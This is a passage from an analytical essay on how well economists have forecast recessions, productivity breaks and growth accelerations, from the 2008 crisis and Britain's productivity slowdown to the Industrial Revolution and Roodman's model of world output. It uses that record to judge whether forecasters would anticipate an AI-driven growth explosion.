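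Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, described the mechanism most precisely. In August 2005 he told a conference of central bankers that new financial products and the way investment managers were paid could increase risk. He warned that a loss of confidence might then freeze lending between banks and cause a full-blown liquidity crisis. He gave no date and called such a downturn improbable but very costly, so his warning was closer to a risk assessment than a forecast. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, it had no effect on the IMF's work. The Fund worried more about a disorderly fall in the dollar, but during the crisis investors bought dollars for safety.

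Some warnings came much too early to act on. In January 1997 two Goldman Sachs economists wrote that longer expansions lead to more debt and complacency, which make financial problems worse when a recession comes. One of them, William Dudley, was president of the New York Fed by the time Potter quoted the passage. Their reasoning was sound, but the crisis came more than ten years later.

The warnings show that attentive people could identify the weakness beforehand, which no one did for the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. As with Greenspan's call in 1996, the success rate of such warnings is unknown, because the evaluators' list leaves out similar ones that proved wrong.

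### The slowdown behind the American recession

US productivity growth had slowed by about 2005, some two years before the recession began, according to John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The recession made this slowdown much harder to see. A forecaster looking at weak growth in 2010 could blame the after-effects of the crisis and reasonably expect them to fade.

Many forecasters expected stronger growth after the crisis than occurred. In October 2008 the Federal Reserve's policymakers projected growth of 2.8 to 3.6% for 2011. Near the end of 2011, Potter called that year disappointing relative to expectations. Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) compares forecasts made during the recovery and finds that a New York Fed model predicted growth as well as private forecasters did and considerably better than the policymakers' median projection.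 The model belongs to a family that the IMF's evaluators had criticized, so such models did not always perform worse than judgment.

The Board staff's forecast errors offer some evidence of the slower trend. Sahm (2015), in *Forecasts of Economic Activity in the Great Recession*, found the forecasts too optimistic about output but suitably pessimistic about the output gap, the difference between actual output and potential output, which is the amount an economy can sustain without rising inflation. For example, if the staff had forecast output of 100 and potential output of 105, and output came in at 97 with the gap still at 5, potential output must have been 102, and the staff had overestimated both by 3. However, economists estimate potential output partly from actual output and tend to lower their estimates after several weak years, which the staff had not yet seen in 2008.

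In Equitable Growth's *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts*, Brad DeLong compared economists' repeatedly revised estimates of US potential output since 1990 with simple extrapolations of output going back to the 1890s. He found that the extrapolations had moved much less, even through the Great Depression and the Second World War, and that the news about long-run growth since 2000 had been very bad. He quotes Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, who advise distrusting anyone who claims to forecast trend growth reliably.

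DeLong suspected that recessions do lasting damage to the economy. If so, forecasters were wrong to expect a full recovery but may have been right about the earlier trend. Alternatively, the trend had changed independently of the recession, and forecasters failed to distinguish that change from temporary shocks. Fernald dates the start of the American slowdown to two years before the recession began in late 2007, which supports the second explanation for at least part of the slowdown.

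### The British rebound that did not come

In Britain, the break in trend coincided with the crisis. *Trend setters* (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025) reports that output per hour grew by 2.2% a year in the decade to mid-2007 and by 0.5% a year from mid-2010 to the end of 2019. If it had grown at the earlier rate from mid-2010, output per hour would have been about 17% higher by the end of 2019.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the UK government's official forecasts since 2010, repeatedly expected productivity growth to recover, but growth repeatedly fell short of its forecasts. It made its largest correction in November 2017, when it cut its forecast for productivity growth in the final year of the forecast period by 0.6 percentage points. This was about ten years after the break, twice as long as most American forecasters had taken to adjust in the 1970s and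 1990s. In March 2020 the OBR cut its forecast by another 0.1 points, citing continued weak growth and Britain's departure from the European Union.

By March 2025 the OBR expected trend productivity growth to settle at about 1.25%, which it justified as roughly halfway between the rates before and after the crisis. That forecast implies a weight of about 44% on the pre-crisis decade's rate of 2.2% and 56% on the post-crisis rate of 0.5%. LSE Politics and Policy's *Budget 2025 how to cure the UK's low productivity* (2025) reports that growth in output per hour was forecast to rise from 0.2% in 2025 to 1.1% in 2026.

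In November 2025 the OBR cut its productivity forecast again, by 0.3 points according to the BBC report *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). It now expected trend productivity growth of 0.7% in 2026, rising to 1.0% in 2030 (Moore, 2025, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). The OBR still expected a recovery, but a much smaller one. A forecast of 1.0% implies a weight of about 29% on the pre-crisis decade, eighteen years after it ended.

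The OBR had reasons to be slow to lower its productivity forecast. Productivity figures are erratic and statisticians revise them, so Christensen and Thwaites think the OBR should rarely change its estimate of the trend. A downgrade is also expensive, since they estimate that cutting forecast annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points would worsen the public finances by £14 billion by 2029–30. They nevertheless considered a downgrade overdue, because outside the pandemic productivity growth had not averaged more than 1% over any five years since 2008.

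The data for 2025 did not clearly justify the OBR's cut to its estimate. Official figures showed output per hour falling by 0.5% in the year to mid-2025. But the survey used to measure hours worked had become unreliable, and Christensen and Thwaites, using tax records instead, found that output per hour rose by 1.6%. IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* (2025) argued that the firmer data were exactly in line with the OBR's March forecast. In City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*, two economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics objected to assuming near-stagnation forever and named AI as a possible source of faster growth. If they are right, the OBR lowered its estimate just as growth was picking up, as the Council of Economic Advisers did in the mid-1990s. The OBR's next forecast, in March 2026, was little changed.

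### Which failure an acceleration would resemble

Forecasters who miss a crisis find out quickly. Between June and October 2008, the Federal Reserve's policymakers lowered their growth forecast for 2009 by about 2 percentage points. The New York Fed's forecasts for 2010, made in 2009 and early 2010, were quite accurate. Missing a break in trend causes smaller errors each year, but they accumulate. By the end of 2019, a forecaster who had extrapolated Britain's pre-crisis productivity trend from 2010 would have been wrong by more than three times as much as the American economy shrank over the worst four quarters of the recession, which was about 5%.

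CBO's record suggests that its errors often persist. If its errors in different years were independent, they would partly cancel out over longer periods, and a typical error of 1.3 percentage points in its two-year forecasts of average growth would imply an error of about 0.8 points in its five-year forecasts. The actual five-year error is 1.1 points, so when CBO is too optimistic about one year, it tends to be too optimistic about the following years as well. Some of this comes from slow recoveries, but changes in productivity trends, which CBO also names as a main source of error, would have the same effect.

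An acceleration caused by new technology would resemble a break in trend more than a crisis. Forecasters would have to judge how fast output per hour will grow for years to come, and they have been slow to revise that judgment both when growth sped up and when it slowed. Growth of 4% instead of 2% would cause yearly errors about as large as Britain's, at least at first, and growth of 10% or more would cause larger errors than in 2008.

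The crisis is still relevant to such a case because the reviews trace much of the failure to forecast it to a feedback loop missing from the models. Nordhaus's singularity also depends on a feedback loop, and economists whose models leave it out will not forecast a self-reinforcing acceleration, however good their data. They would probably have longer to notice one than they had in 2008, because banks can stop lending within days, while factories and power stations take years to build.

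## Pooled records of recessions, booms and growth accelerations

Pooling many countries gives a far larger sample than the two American breaks, but the large archives of forecasts mostly concern recessions, which are usually temporary shocks rather than structural breaks. Multi-country studies of lasting changes in growth often test statistical predictors instead of published forecasts.

### Recessions and booms in 63 countries

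An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts with outcomes in 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. The private forecasts are the consensus, or average, forecasts published by Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters, and the official forecasts are from the IMF. The paper defines a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%).

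In April of the year before each recession, the consensus forecast was for output to fall in only 5 of the 153 cases. On average, forecasters expected growth of about 3% in the recession year. The table shows how the consensus changed as the recession approached. The last column gives the average overestimate of growth in recession years, in percentage points.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other cases) | Average error |
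|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 |

All five early successes were for recessions in 2008 or later. The consensus missed all 70 recessions before 2008, including some that continued an earlier decline. Argentina's output fell every year from 1999 to 2002, yet in April 2001 the average forecast was still for growth in 2002, when output fell by 11%.

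The two misses on the American breaks could rule out only a success rate above about 78%. If recessions were independent, 70 misses out of 70 would rule out a rate above about 4%. The true limit is looser because recessions cluster, and 40 of the 153 occurred in 2009. But leaving out 2009 would raise the success rate only to 5 in 113, or 4.4%, even if all five successes fell in other years.

Official forecasters did no better than the consensus. In its April forecasts for the following year, the IMF predicted 6 of the 153 recessions and raised 14 false alarms. Across all years, its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the consensus. In October forecasts for the following year, the consensus was more accurate than the IMF in 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14 of them.

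An and colleagues also identified 175 booms, which they defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasters initially predicted ordinary growth for these years and began raising their forecasts around the middle of the year before. In December of the boom year, their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low, whereas by December of a recession year they essentially matched actual growth. Loungani and Tamirisa (2009), in *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, found something similar in emerging and developing economies, where forecasters' errors were three and a half times as large for the fastest recoveries as for the slowest. In advanced economies, the pace of recovery made little difference to the size of the errors.

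These comparisons select years by outcome, which is somewhat unfair to forecasters. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3% in a normal year and −3% in a recession, and puts the chance of a recession at 30%. Her average forecast is 1.2%. If she publishes that figure and a recession comes, she will appear to have missed it, even though her probability may have been right. With these growth rates, she would publish a negative figure only if she thought a recession more likely than not. Forecasters with little information about the coming year should also stay close to the average, so their forecasts will look too cautious in every extreme year.

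A test on revisions avoids this problem because it uses all years. If forecasters use news fully as it arrives, their next revision should not be predictable from their last one, but An and colleagues found that it was. When private forecasters lowered a forecast by 1 point between October and April, they typically lowered it by 0.35 points more by the following October than they otherwise would have. For the IMF the figure was 0.21 points. In recession years forecasters revised faster and the pattern was no longer statistically detectable, but the revisions still came too late to prevent large errors.

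### Lasting changes in growth

Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between countries' growth in one decade and their growth in the next. Features that economists often used to explain growth, such as education and political stability, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across decades. Because these features change so little, they cannot account for most of the variation in growth, which changes much more.

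Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, repeated the exercise with two more decades of data and up to 142 countries. Correlations between growth in adjacent decades ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, so growth in one decade accounted for 6 to 13% of the variation in the next. The correlation between growth in the 1970s and the 2000s was about zero.

Growth persists only weakly from one decade to the next, so countries that grow unusually fast or slowly tend to move back toward the average, a pattern called regression to the mean. Part of what makes a decade's growth exceptional is temporary and usually does not recur in the next. Pritchett and Summers estimated that a country growing 3 percentage points faster than average in one decade can be expected to grow about 1 point faster in the next.

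Economists' forecasts assume that growth rates persist more than they do. Pritchett and Summers found that in the IMF's October 2013 forecasts for 185 countries, each extra percentage point of growth in 2003–12 was associated with an extra 0.48 points of forecast growth in 2014–18. In a comparable earlier period, an extra point of past growth was associated with only 0.26 points of extra actual growth later. They also give older examples, including the 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's textbook, in which he saw a substantial chance that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one by the 1980s.

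Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched for sharp and lasting increases in growth. Growth in output per person had to average at least 3.5% a year over eight years, at least 2 percentage points more than before. Output also had to end above its previous peak, which excluded mere recoveries. They found 83 accelerations between 1957 and 1992, with an average size of 4.7 percentage points. A typical country had about a 25% chance of starting one in any given decade.

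Accelerations were therefore common, but they were very hard to predict. Hausmann and colleagues tested three possible triggers and allowed each up to five years to take effect. Changes of political regime preceded or accompanied about half the accelerations, but only 14% of regime changes led to one. Economic liberalization preceded or accompanied 14.5% of accelerations, and fewer than one in five liberalizations led to one. An acceleration followed only about 5% of large improvements in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports.

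Hausmann and colleagues then combined the triggers in a statistical model of when accelerations begin. The model gave the accelerations that did occur an average probability of 10.1%, compared with 6.6% for a forecast based only on how common accelerations were. They calculated the model's probabilities on the same data they had used to fit it, so a forecaster working in real time would probably have done worse. The exercise tests a particular set of variables rather than the judgment of actual forecasters, but it suggests that forecasters were not overlooking an obvious signal in the standard data.

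Even afterward, economists could disagree about whether an acceleration had happened. Hausmann and colleagues checked 53 of the episodes they had found in one international data set against World Bank data, and 13 no longer qualified. Britain's 1982 acceleration was excluded because growth afterward was 3.49%, just below the required 3.5%. In Haiti after 1990, growth rose by 15 percentage points according to the first data set but fell by 3.6 points according to the World Bank's.

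Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth*, studied long-run forecasts directly. They collected 308 twenty-year projections for 70 mostly poor countries, which IMF and World Bank staff had made since 2006 to judge whether governments could carry their debts. From growth between 1950 and 2010 they also estimated a simple rule based on regression to the mean:

expected growth over the next decade = 1.26 + 0.31 × growth over the last decade.

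For a country with past growth of 2.4% a year per person, the sample average, the rule gives 2.0%, while the typical staff forecast was 3.1%. The staff also forecast faster growth than the rule did for countries that had grown slowly, so they were not simply extrapolating. The gap between the staff forecasts and the rule was even wider at twenty years.

Those twenty-year projections were too recent to compare with outcomes, so Ho and Mauro examined the IMF's shorter forecasts from 1990 to 2012 for 188 countries. The median forecast was about right for the next year and 0.34 points too high five years ahead. The rule was 0.08 points too low at five years, but it had an advantage because they estimated it partly on data from the period it was predicting. According to the IMF (2019), ten-year-ahead forecasts of world growth were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010.

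This average error weakens the argument that forecasters' poor record is a reason to expect explosive growth. Long-run forecasts have more often been too high than too low, so correcting for their usual bias would lower them. The record is a better reason to widen the range of outcomes around a forecast than to raise the forecast.

Regression to the mean is also a poor guide to a break at the technological frontier. Pritchett and Summers note that extrapolating Danish growth from around the First World War would have predicted Denmark's income per head in 2010 to within about 1%. Denmark was growing close to the world average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave nearly the same forecast. Neither method can predict a rise in the average itself. Easterly and colleagues suggested that worldwide technological change may set the long-run growth rate, while each country's characteristics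 determine how rich it is relative to others. If so, a new technology could change growth everywhere without any sign of it in past differences between countries.

### Why forecasters miss turning points

An and colleagues considered three kinds of explanation but did not claim to decide between them. Forecasters may lack the information to foresee a turning point, lack a reason to announce one, or cling to their existing beliefs.

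There is good evidence that limited information contributes to forecast errors. Data arrive late, and some models cannot easily produce large departures from normal growth. The consensus improved as data came in, and by October of the year being forecast it showed falling output in 151 cases, almost exactly the true number of 153. If forecasters were always reluctant to announce recessions, the number would have stayed too low. However, by October a recession is usually public knowledge, so forecasters risk little by acknowledging it.

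Some recessions follow financial crises, which are hard to foresee. In advanced economies, Loungani and Tamirisa found that forecasters overestimated growth by an average of 3.0 percentage points in recessions a year after a banking crisis, compared with 1.3 points in all recessions. But crises do not fully explain the errors. When An and colleagues excluded recessions that followed currency or debt crises, they found that forecasters had missed the rest in much the same way.

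The incentive explanation is that a forecaster may lose more reputation by wrongly announcing a recession than they gain by correctly announcing one. The early forecasts, with 148 misses and 8 false alarms, are consistent with this, but also with honest forecasting by people who had little information. An and colleagues regard the missed booms as some evidence against the incentive explanation, since a forecaster who feared only false warnings of recession would have no reason to miss booms.

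Forecasters may also herd, avoiding unusual predictions because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong with everyone else. Herding would explain missed booms as well as missed recessions. The close match between private and IMF errors is consistent with herding, but also with forecasters' reliance on the same data. Averages such as the consensus cannot show which explanation is right, because they discard the differences between individual forecasters. The groupthink that evaluators found at the IMF after the 2008 crisis is better evidence of pressure to conform.

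Ho and Mauro found that the IMF overestimated growth by about half a point more for countries about to enter an IMF lending program than for other countries. As a lender, the IMF might prefer hopeful forecasts, but countries also turn to it when their economies do unexpectedly badly, which would produce the same pattern. The long-run forecasts of Consensus Economics and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, were about as optimistic relative to the rule as the IMF's, although neither body makes such loans.

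Nordhaus argued in 1987 that people absorb good and bad news too slowly. The predictable revisions are the best support for this, but they do not prove it, because forecasters who cannot immediately tell news from noise would also adjust gradually. An and colleagues count the missed booms as evidence for both Nordhaus's explanation and the explanation that forecasters have poor information, so the booms cannot be used to choose between the two.

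If forecasters fail to predict accelerations simply because they lack information, their published figures show what they believe. But if they are afraid to stand out, some may expect faster growth than they publish, and an anonymous survey would be more informative than an official projection.

### What a missing forecast is worth

The counts from An and colleagues are enough to replace the invented numbers used earlier for the value of a missing forecast. In April of the year before, the consensus included no recession in 148 of the 153 cases where one was coming, or 96.7%. It included none in 1,145 of the 1,153 other cases, or 99.3%. The likelihood ratio is therefore

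(148 ÷ 153) ÷ (1,145 ÷ 1,153) ≈ 0.974.

Learning that economists had not forecast a recession should barely have changed anyone's estimate of its probability. Someone who had put the probability at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, would multiply those odds by 0.974 to get 0.108, a probability of 9.8%. The IMF's forecasts give almost the same ratio, 0.973.

A forecast of a recession was much more informative. Its likelihood ratio is about 4.7, enough to raise the probability of a recession from 10% to 34%, but this ratio is based on only 13 forecasts, 5 of which were right.

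The lack of a recession forecast became stronger evidence against a recession as the recession year approached and progressed. Its likelihood ratio was 0.92 in October of the year before, 0.46 in April of the recession year and 0.24 that October. At 0.24, the lack of a forecast would have reduced a 10% probability of recession to about 2.5%.

The calculation treats a forecast of 0.5% growth the same as one of 3%, so it loses some information. The loss is probably small for the earliest forecasts, because forecasts for recession years made the previous April were still close to the usual average.

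Applying the result to an AI-driven acceleration assumes that economists would be about as likely to miss it as they are to miss a recession. They might do better, because a new technology can be visible for years before it affects output. If they foresaw half of such accelerations, with the same rate of false alarms, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.5, and the absence of a forecast would lower the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 5.3%. For the probability to fall to 1%, they would have to foresee about 91% of such accelerations. Nothing in the pooled records suggests that forecasters come close to that rate a year or more in advance.

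No existing sample can test the assumption. The fastest growth that Hausmann and colleagues found after any acceleration was 12.7% a year, in Haiti, though the World Bank's data show a decline there. The next fastest was 12.4% in Romania after 1979, followed by 11.7% in Botswana after 1969. These countries could grow by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which the world's leading economies cannot do to the same extent. Accelerations were also less common in richer countries, with a yearly probability of 2.1% in the richest quarter and 3.5% in the poorest.

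Output falls in about 12% of country-years in the archive, and that frequency can also serve as the starting probability of a recession. A growth explosion has no comparable frequency, because the nearest precedent, the Industrial Revolution, is a single case. The starting probability of a growth explosion therefore has to come mainly from arguments about the technology and the economy.

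## The Industrial Revolution: what contemporaries foresaw and what later data show

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from an economy that ran on muscle, wood, wind and water to one that ran on machines and coal. It happened first in Britain, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and is the clearest case of a lasting acceleration of growth in the world's leading economy. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the founders of classical economics, wrote while it was under way, and all three argued that growth must eventually stop.

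### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith wrote that a country would stop growing once it had acquired the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate, location and laws allowed, and that its wages and profits would then both be low. Economists came to call this the stationary state. Smith thought that China had long been in it, but that perhaps no country had yet reached the limit set by soil, climate and location alone. He also reported the belief that Great Britain's population would take at least five hundred years to double, but it doubled between 1801 and 1851.

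Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) argued that living standards could not keep rising. Unchecked, a population could double every 25 years, while food production could at best grow by a fixed amount over the same period. At those rates, after a century there would be sixteen times as many people and five times as much food. Malthus expected hunger, disease and late marriage to prevent this by holding population down to what the land could feed, so any gain in output would end up supporting more people at about the old standard of living.

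Ricardo, in his *Principles* (1817), extended the argument to investment. As population grows, farmers turn to worse land and food becomes more expensive. Employers have to pay higher wages so that workers can eat, profits fall, and eventually nobody has a reason to invest. Better machinery and farming methods interrupt the decline from time to time but do not end it. In 1820 Ricardo added that a country able to buy its food abroad with manufactured goods could go on growing for an indefinite time, and that even the richest country in Europe was far from the limit. So he did not predict that British growth would end soon, but neither he nor the others expected output per person to rise generation after generation.

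In an essay quoted in Knowledge Problem's *The Industrial Revolution Required More Energy Resources*, the historian E. A. Wrigley says that the best-informed contemporaries "firmly dismissed the possibility" of the coming transformation, and had an excellent reason to. He considers their reasoning sound for the economies they knew. Wrigley (2003) calls these "organic economies" because almost everything people made came from plants or animals, so the productivity of the land limited output. Plants also fed the people and animals that did most of the mechanical work. Coal removed this limit by supplying energy that plants had stored over millions of years.

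The evidence of the previous five centuries also supported their view. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) compares English wages with population. When plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, real wages rose substantially, and when the population recovered, they fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Real wages also fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. Malthus described the past well, but his account was ceasing to apply at about the time he published it.

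Ramani and Wang's case against explosive growth from AI has the same structure, except that the bottleneck is tasks that are hard to automate rather than land. Such an argument can be correct for centuries and then fail when someone finds a way around the bottleneck. But one such failure does not show that the next bottleneck will also be overcome.

### Contemporaries who expected more

Some of the classical economists' contemporaries were more optimistic. Josiah Tucker, a clergyman who wrote on trade, argued in 1774 that nobody could set limits on progress in farming and manufacturing. He thought it more likely that people had only just begun to make useful discoveries than that they had run out of them. The French philosopher Condorcet, in a book published in 1795, expected ever smaller plots of land to feed ever more people. Malthus wrote his essay partly to refute him.

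In 1814 Patrick Colquhoun, a magistrate who compiled statistics, published an estimate of Britain's wealth. He found the progress of manufacturing over the previous thirty years astonishing, and singled out steam engines and the machinery used to make cotton and woolen cloth. He was judging what had already happened, and he based his judgment on particular industries rather than the whole economy.

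The historian Thomas Macaulay made the most specific forecast. In 1830 he imagined telling his readers that by 1930 fifty million people would live in the British Isles, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his own day, with machines not yet invented in every house. He said many people would think such a prophet insane. About 49 million people lived there around 1931, and they were much richer. Macaulay also imagined, wrongly, that there would be farms on the top of Ben Nevis and that people would travel only by steam. He had no theory of growth, but he saw no reason to expect only decline after a past of steady improvement.

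Macaulay was right because he extrapolated a trend that happened to continue. In 2007, an equally confident extrapolation of British productivity growth would have failed badly. Tucker and Condorcet gave no dates or rates, so it is hard to say how much they foresaw.

Professional opinion changed slowly. In 1848 John Stuart Mill, the leading British economist of his generation, still described old, rich countries as "on the very verge of the stationary state". He thought technical improvements, cheap imported food and investment abroad were among the things keeping them from it. By the estimates described below, British output per person had risen by about 30% in the 26 years to 1848.

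### How historians reconstructed the growth figures

Nobody published annual figures for national output at the time, so historians have estimated them from records of harvests, trade, taxes, wages and prices. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole produced the first widely used estimates in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962). They estimated that growth in total output rose suddenly, from well under 1% a year in the decades before 1780 to about 2.1% between 1780 and 1801 and 3.1% between 1801 and 1831.

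In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised earlier estimates of British growth downward. Their joint figures, published in 1992, are about 1.4% a year for 1780–1801 and 1.9% for 1801–31. Their estimates are lower partly because they gave less weight to cotton, which grew very fast from a very small base. For example, if cotton output grew by 8% a year and everything else by 1%, total growth would be 2.4% if cotton made up 20% of the economy, but 1.35% if it made up 5%.

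The revision is proportionally larger for output per person. The population grew by roughly 1% a year in the first of these periods and 1.4% in the second, so output per person grew by about 1.1% and then 1.6% a year on Deane and Cole's figures, but only 0.4% and 0.5% on those of Crafts and Harley. Working backward from 1831, output per person in 1780 was about half its 1831 level on the older figures and about four fifths on the newer ones. If the newer figures are right, more of Britain's growth came before 1780 than historians had thought.

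Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues later extended the accounts back to the thirteenth century in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015). They found that output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. Their figures for the Industrial Revolution are close to those of Crafts and Harley.

### When English growth began to rise

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, extended Broadberry's annual series to 1913 and fitted a trend made of straight segments. The trend for output per person jumps in level at the Black Death of 1348 and changes slope in 1663, 1707 and 1822. It grows by 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from 1663 to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822, and 1.03% after 1822. The 95% confidence intervals for the last two periods, 0.21 to 0.33% and 0.97 to 1.09%, don't overlap, so the acceleration after 1822 is statistically clear.

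The dates are less certain. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, guided by Broadberry's account, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. An earlier study they cite fitted two breaks to a longer version of the same series, running to 2011, and found them in 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills place the main break in total output, rather than output per person, in 1781, when growth rose from 0.60% to 2.04% a year. For the next forty years, much of the faster growth went into supporting a larger population, as Malthus would have expected.

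Bouscasse and colleagues estimated TFP rather than output per person, and avoided the need for national accounts. Their simplest model assumes that the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. In logarithms,

real wage = constant + productivity − *α* × population,

where *α* measures how strongly a larger population depresses wages. The Black Death killed much of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy, which allowed the researchers to estimate *α* from the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s. The result was 0.70, which means that halving the population raises real wages by about 62%. With *α* known, any change in wages that population cannot explain counts as a change in productivity.

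In their full model, Bouscasse and colleagues found no productivity growth before 1600, growth of 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 (95% interval 1 to 4%), and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860 (3 to 8%). They imposed the second break, in 1810, but estimated the date of the first from the data. That estimate is imprecise. In the simple model, the probability that the first break came before the Civil War began in 1642 is 59%.

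The size of the second break depends heavily on the model. In the simple version, productivity growth after 1810 is 19% a decade. Adding capital lowers it to 16%. It falls to 5% once the model also allows land to become less important to production as coal replaces wood and animal power. In that version, much of the Industrial Revolution appears as an escape from the limits of land rather than faster productivity growth.

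The estimate of productivity growth after 1600 has also fallen with each draft. It was 4% a decade in the abstract of the first draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), 3% in the draft that Bouscasse and colleagues circulated in 2023, and 2% in the published article. All three versions date the start of growth to 1600. A rival series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, based on wages, rents and returns to capital, shows productivity in the mid-nineteenth century no higher than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's 2010 version, which produced a false drop of about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s.

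### How long the change would have taken to notice

Suppose an observer at the time had today's data and knew the old trend exactly. After 1822, output per person grew 0.76 percentage points a year faster than that trend. But the size and persistence of the shocks that Crafts and Mills estimate imply that output per person typically strayed about 7% from its trend even without a break. If the observer waited for a gap twice that size before declaring a break, the average gap would reach the threshold after about 18 years, in 1840, and the chance of having noticed by then would be about even. The chance would reach 80% after about 26 years, in 1848.

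The table shows the same calculation for other breaks. The productivity rows are rougher because they combine the noise from Bouscasse and colleagues' simple model with the growth rates from their full model.

| Series | Break | Growth before and after (% a year) | Years for an even chance of noticing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 1600 | 0 and 0.2 | 65 | 110 |
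| Total output | 1781 | 0.60 and 2.04 | 10 | 14 |
| Productivity | 1810 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 37 | 60 |
| Output per person | 1822 | 0.27 and 1.03 | 18 | 26 |

These are minimum delays, because a real observer would have had to estimate the old trend, would not have known when to start counting, and would have raised more false alarms by checking every year. Crafts and Mills also tried a more flexible trend that can bend at any time. Its standard errors, about 0.8 percentage points, are so large that growth per person is never clearly above zero by the usual test, even in the late nineteenth century. They regard this as a defect of the method, but an observer in 1850 would have had no firm reason to prefer a trend made of straight segments.

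Data on total output would have shown the change much sooner, by the early 1790s, before Malthus published his essay. The data would not have refuted him, because his theory allowed total output to grow as long as population grew with it.

Contemporaries did not know the size of the population. In 1696 Gregory King, whose estimates were the best of the age, expected the English population to take about 600 years to double to 11 million. England and Wales passed that number before 1821. The population grew between 1688 and 1780, but the philosopher Richard Price argued in 1780 that it had fallen. In 1798 Malthus put the population of Great Britain at about 7 million, while the first census, three years later, counted 10.5 million.

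Adam Smith thought it certain that England produced much more in 1776 than it had in 1660, yet every few years since then someone had published a plausible book or pamphlet to show that the country was in decline. He explained that progress was too gradual to see without comparing periods far apart. His starting date of 1660 is within three years of the one Crafts and Mills chose for the first acceleration in growth, but he was writing more than a century later.

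### A backtest on twelve thousand years of world output

A forecaster who could not have predicted the Industrial Revolution might still have given something like it a realistic probability. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, tested whether a statistical model could have done so. In Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the growth rate of world output depends on its level:

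growth rate = *s* × (world output)^*B* + a constant + random shocks.

Growth is steady on average if *B* is zero, but if *B* is positive, a larger economy grows faster, for instance because more people produce more ideas and everyone can use them. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data going back to 10,000 BC, is 0.55, so each doubling of world output multiplies the main part of the growth rate by about 1.46. Doublings then come faster and faster, and in the equation output reaches infinity at a finite date. His median estimate of that date is 2047, which he takes as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a literal prediction.

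When Roodman fitted the model to the whole series, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is a weak test because the fit already used data from the Industrial Revolution. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) describes a backtest in which he fitted the model only to data through 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths. He repeated the exercise for later dates, each time using all the earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

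If the model were right, each value would have a one-in-ten chance of landing above the 90th percentile, independently of the others. The chance of three in a row anywhere among the fourteen values Roodman tested would then be at most about 1.2%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

A forecaster using the model in 1700 would still have done better than the classical economists, by giving about a one-in-twenty chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. But 1820 is a poor test of whether the model anticipated industrialization. By Angus Maddison's estimates, the main source of Roodman's data, Britain accounted for only about 8% of the rise in world output between 1700 and 1820, while China, whose population grew enormously, accounted for nearly half. The values for 1870 and 1913 are better tests, and the model again gave too low a probability to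 output as high as it was in those years, even though its data included the earlier acceleration.

Hindsight also helped Roodman choose his equation, in which growth rises with the size of the economy. He knew that growth had accelerated after 1700, but nobody in 1700 had a reason to prefer such an equation. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population and, partly as a joke, predicted that population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. The forecast failed because the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Roodman's predicted date has also moved later. His median year for the explosion was 2031 using data up to 2000, and adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047.

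### Poor early data and distinct modes of growth

World output before 1500 is largely guesswork. Roodman adopts margins of error of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. He also had to assume that income per person rose in proportion to population between the few dates with estimates, though the opposite happened in Europe after the Black Death. To see how much this mattered, he scaled all the figures down by their margins of error and then up, which moved the median date only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. This is reassuring about errors in one direction, but less so about errors that differ from century to century and blur the timing of early growth.

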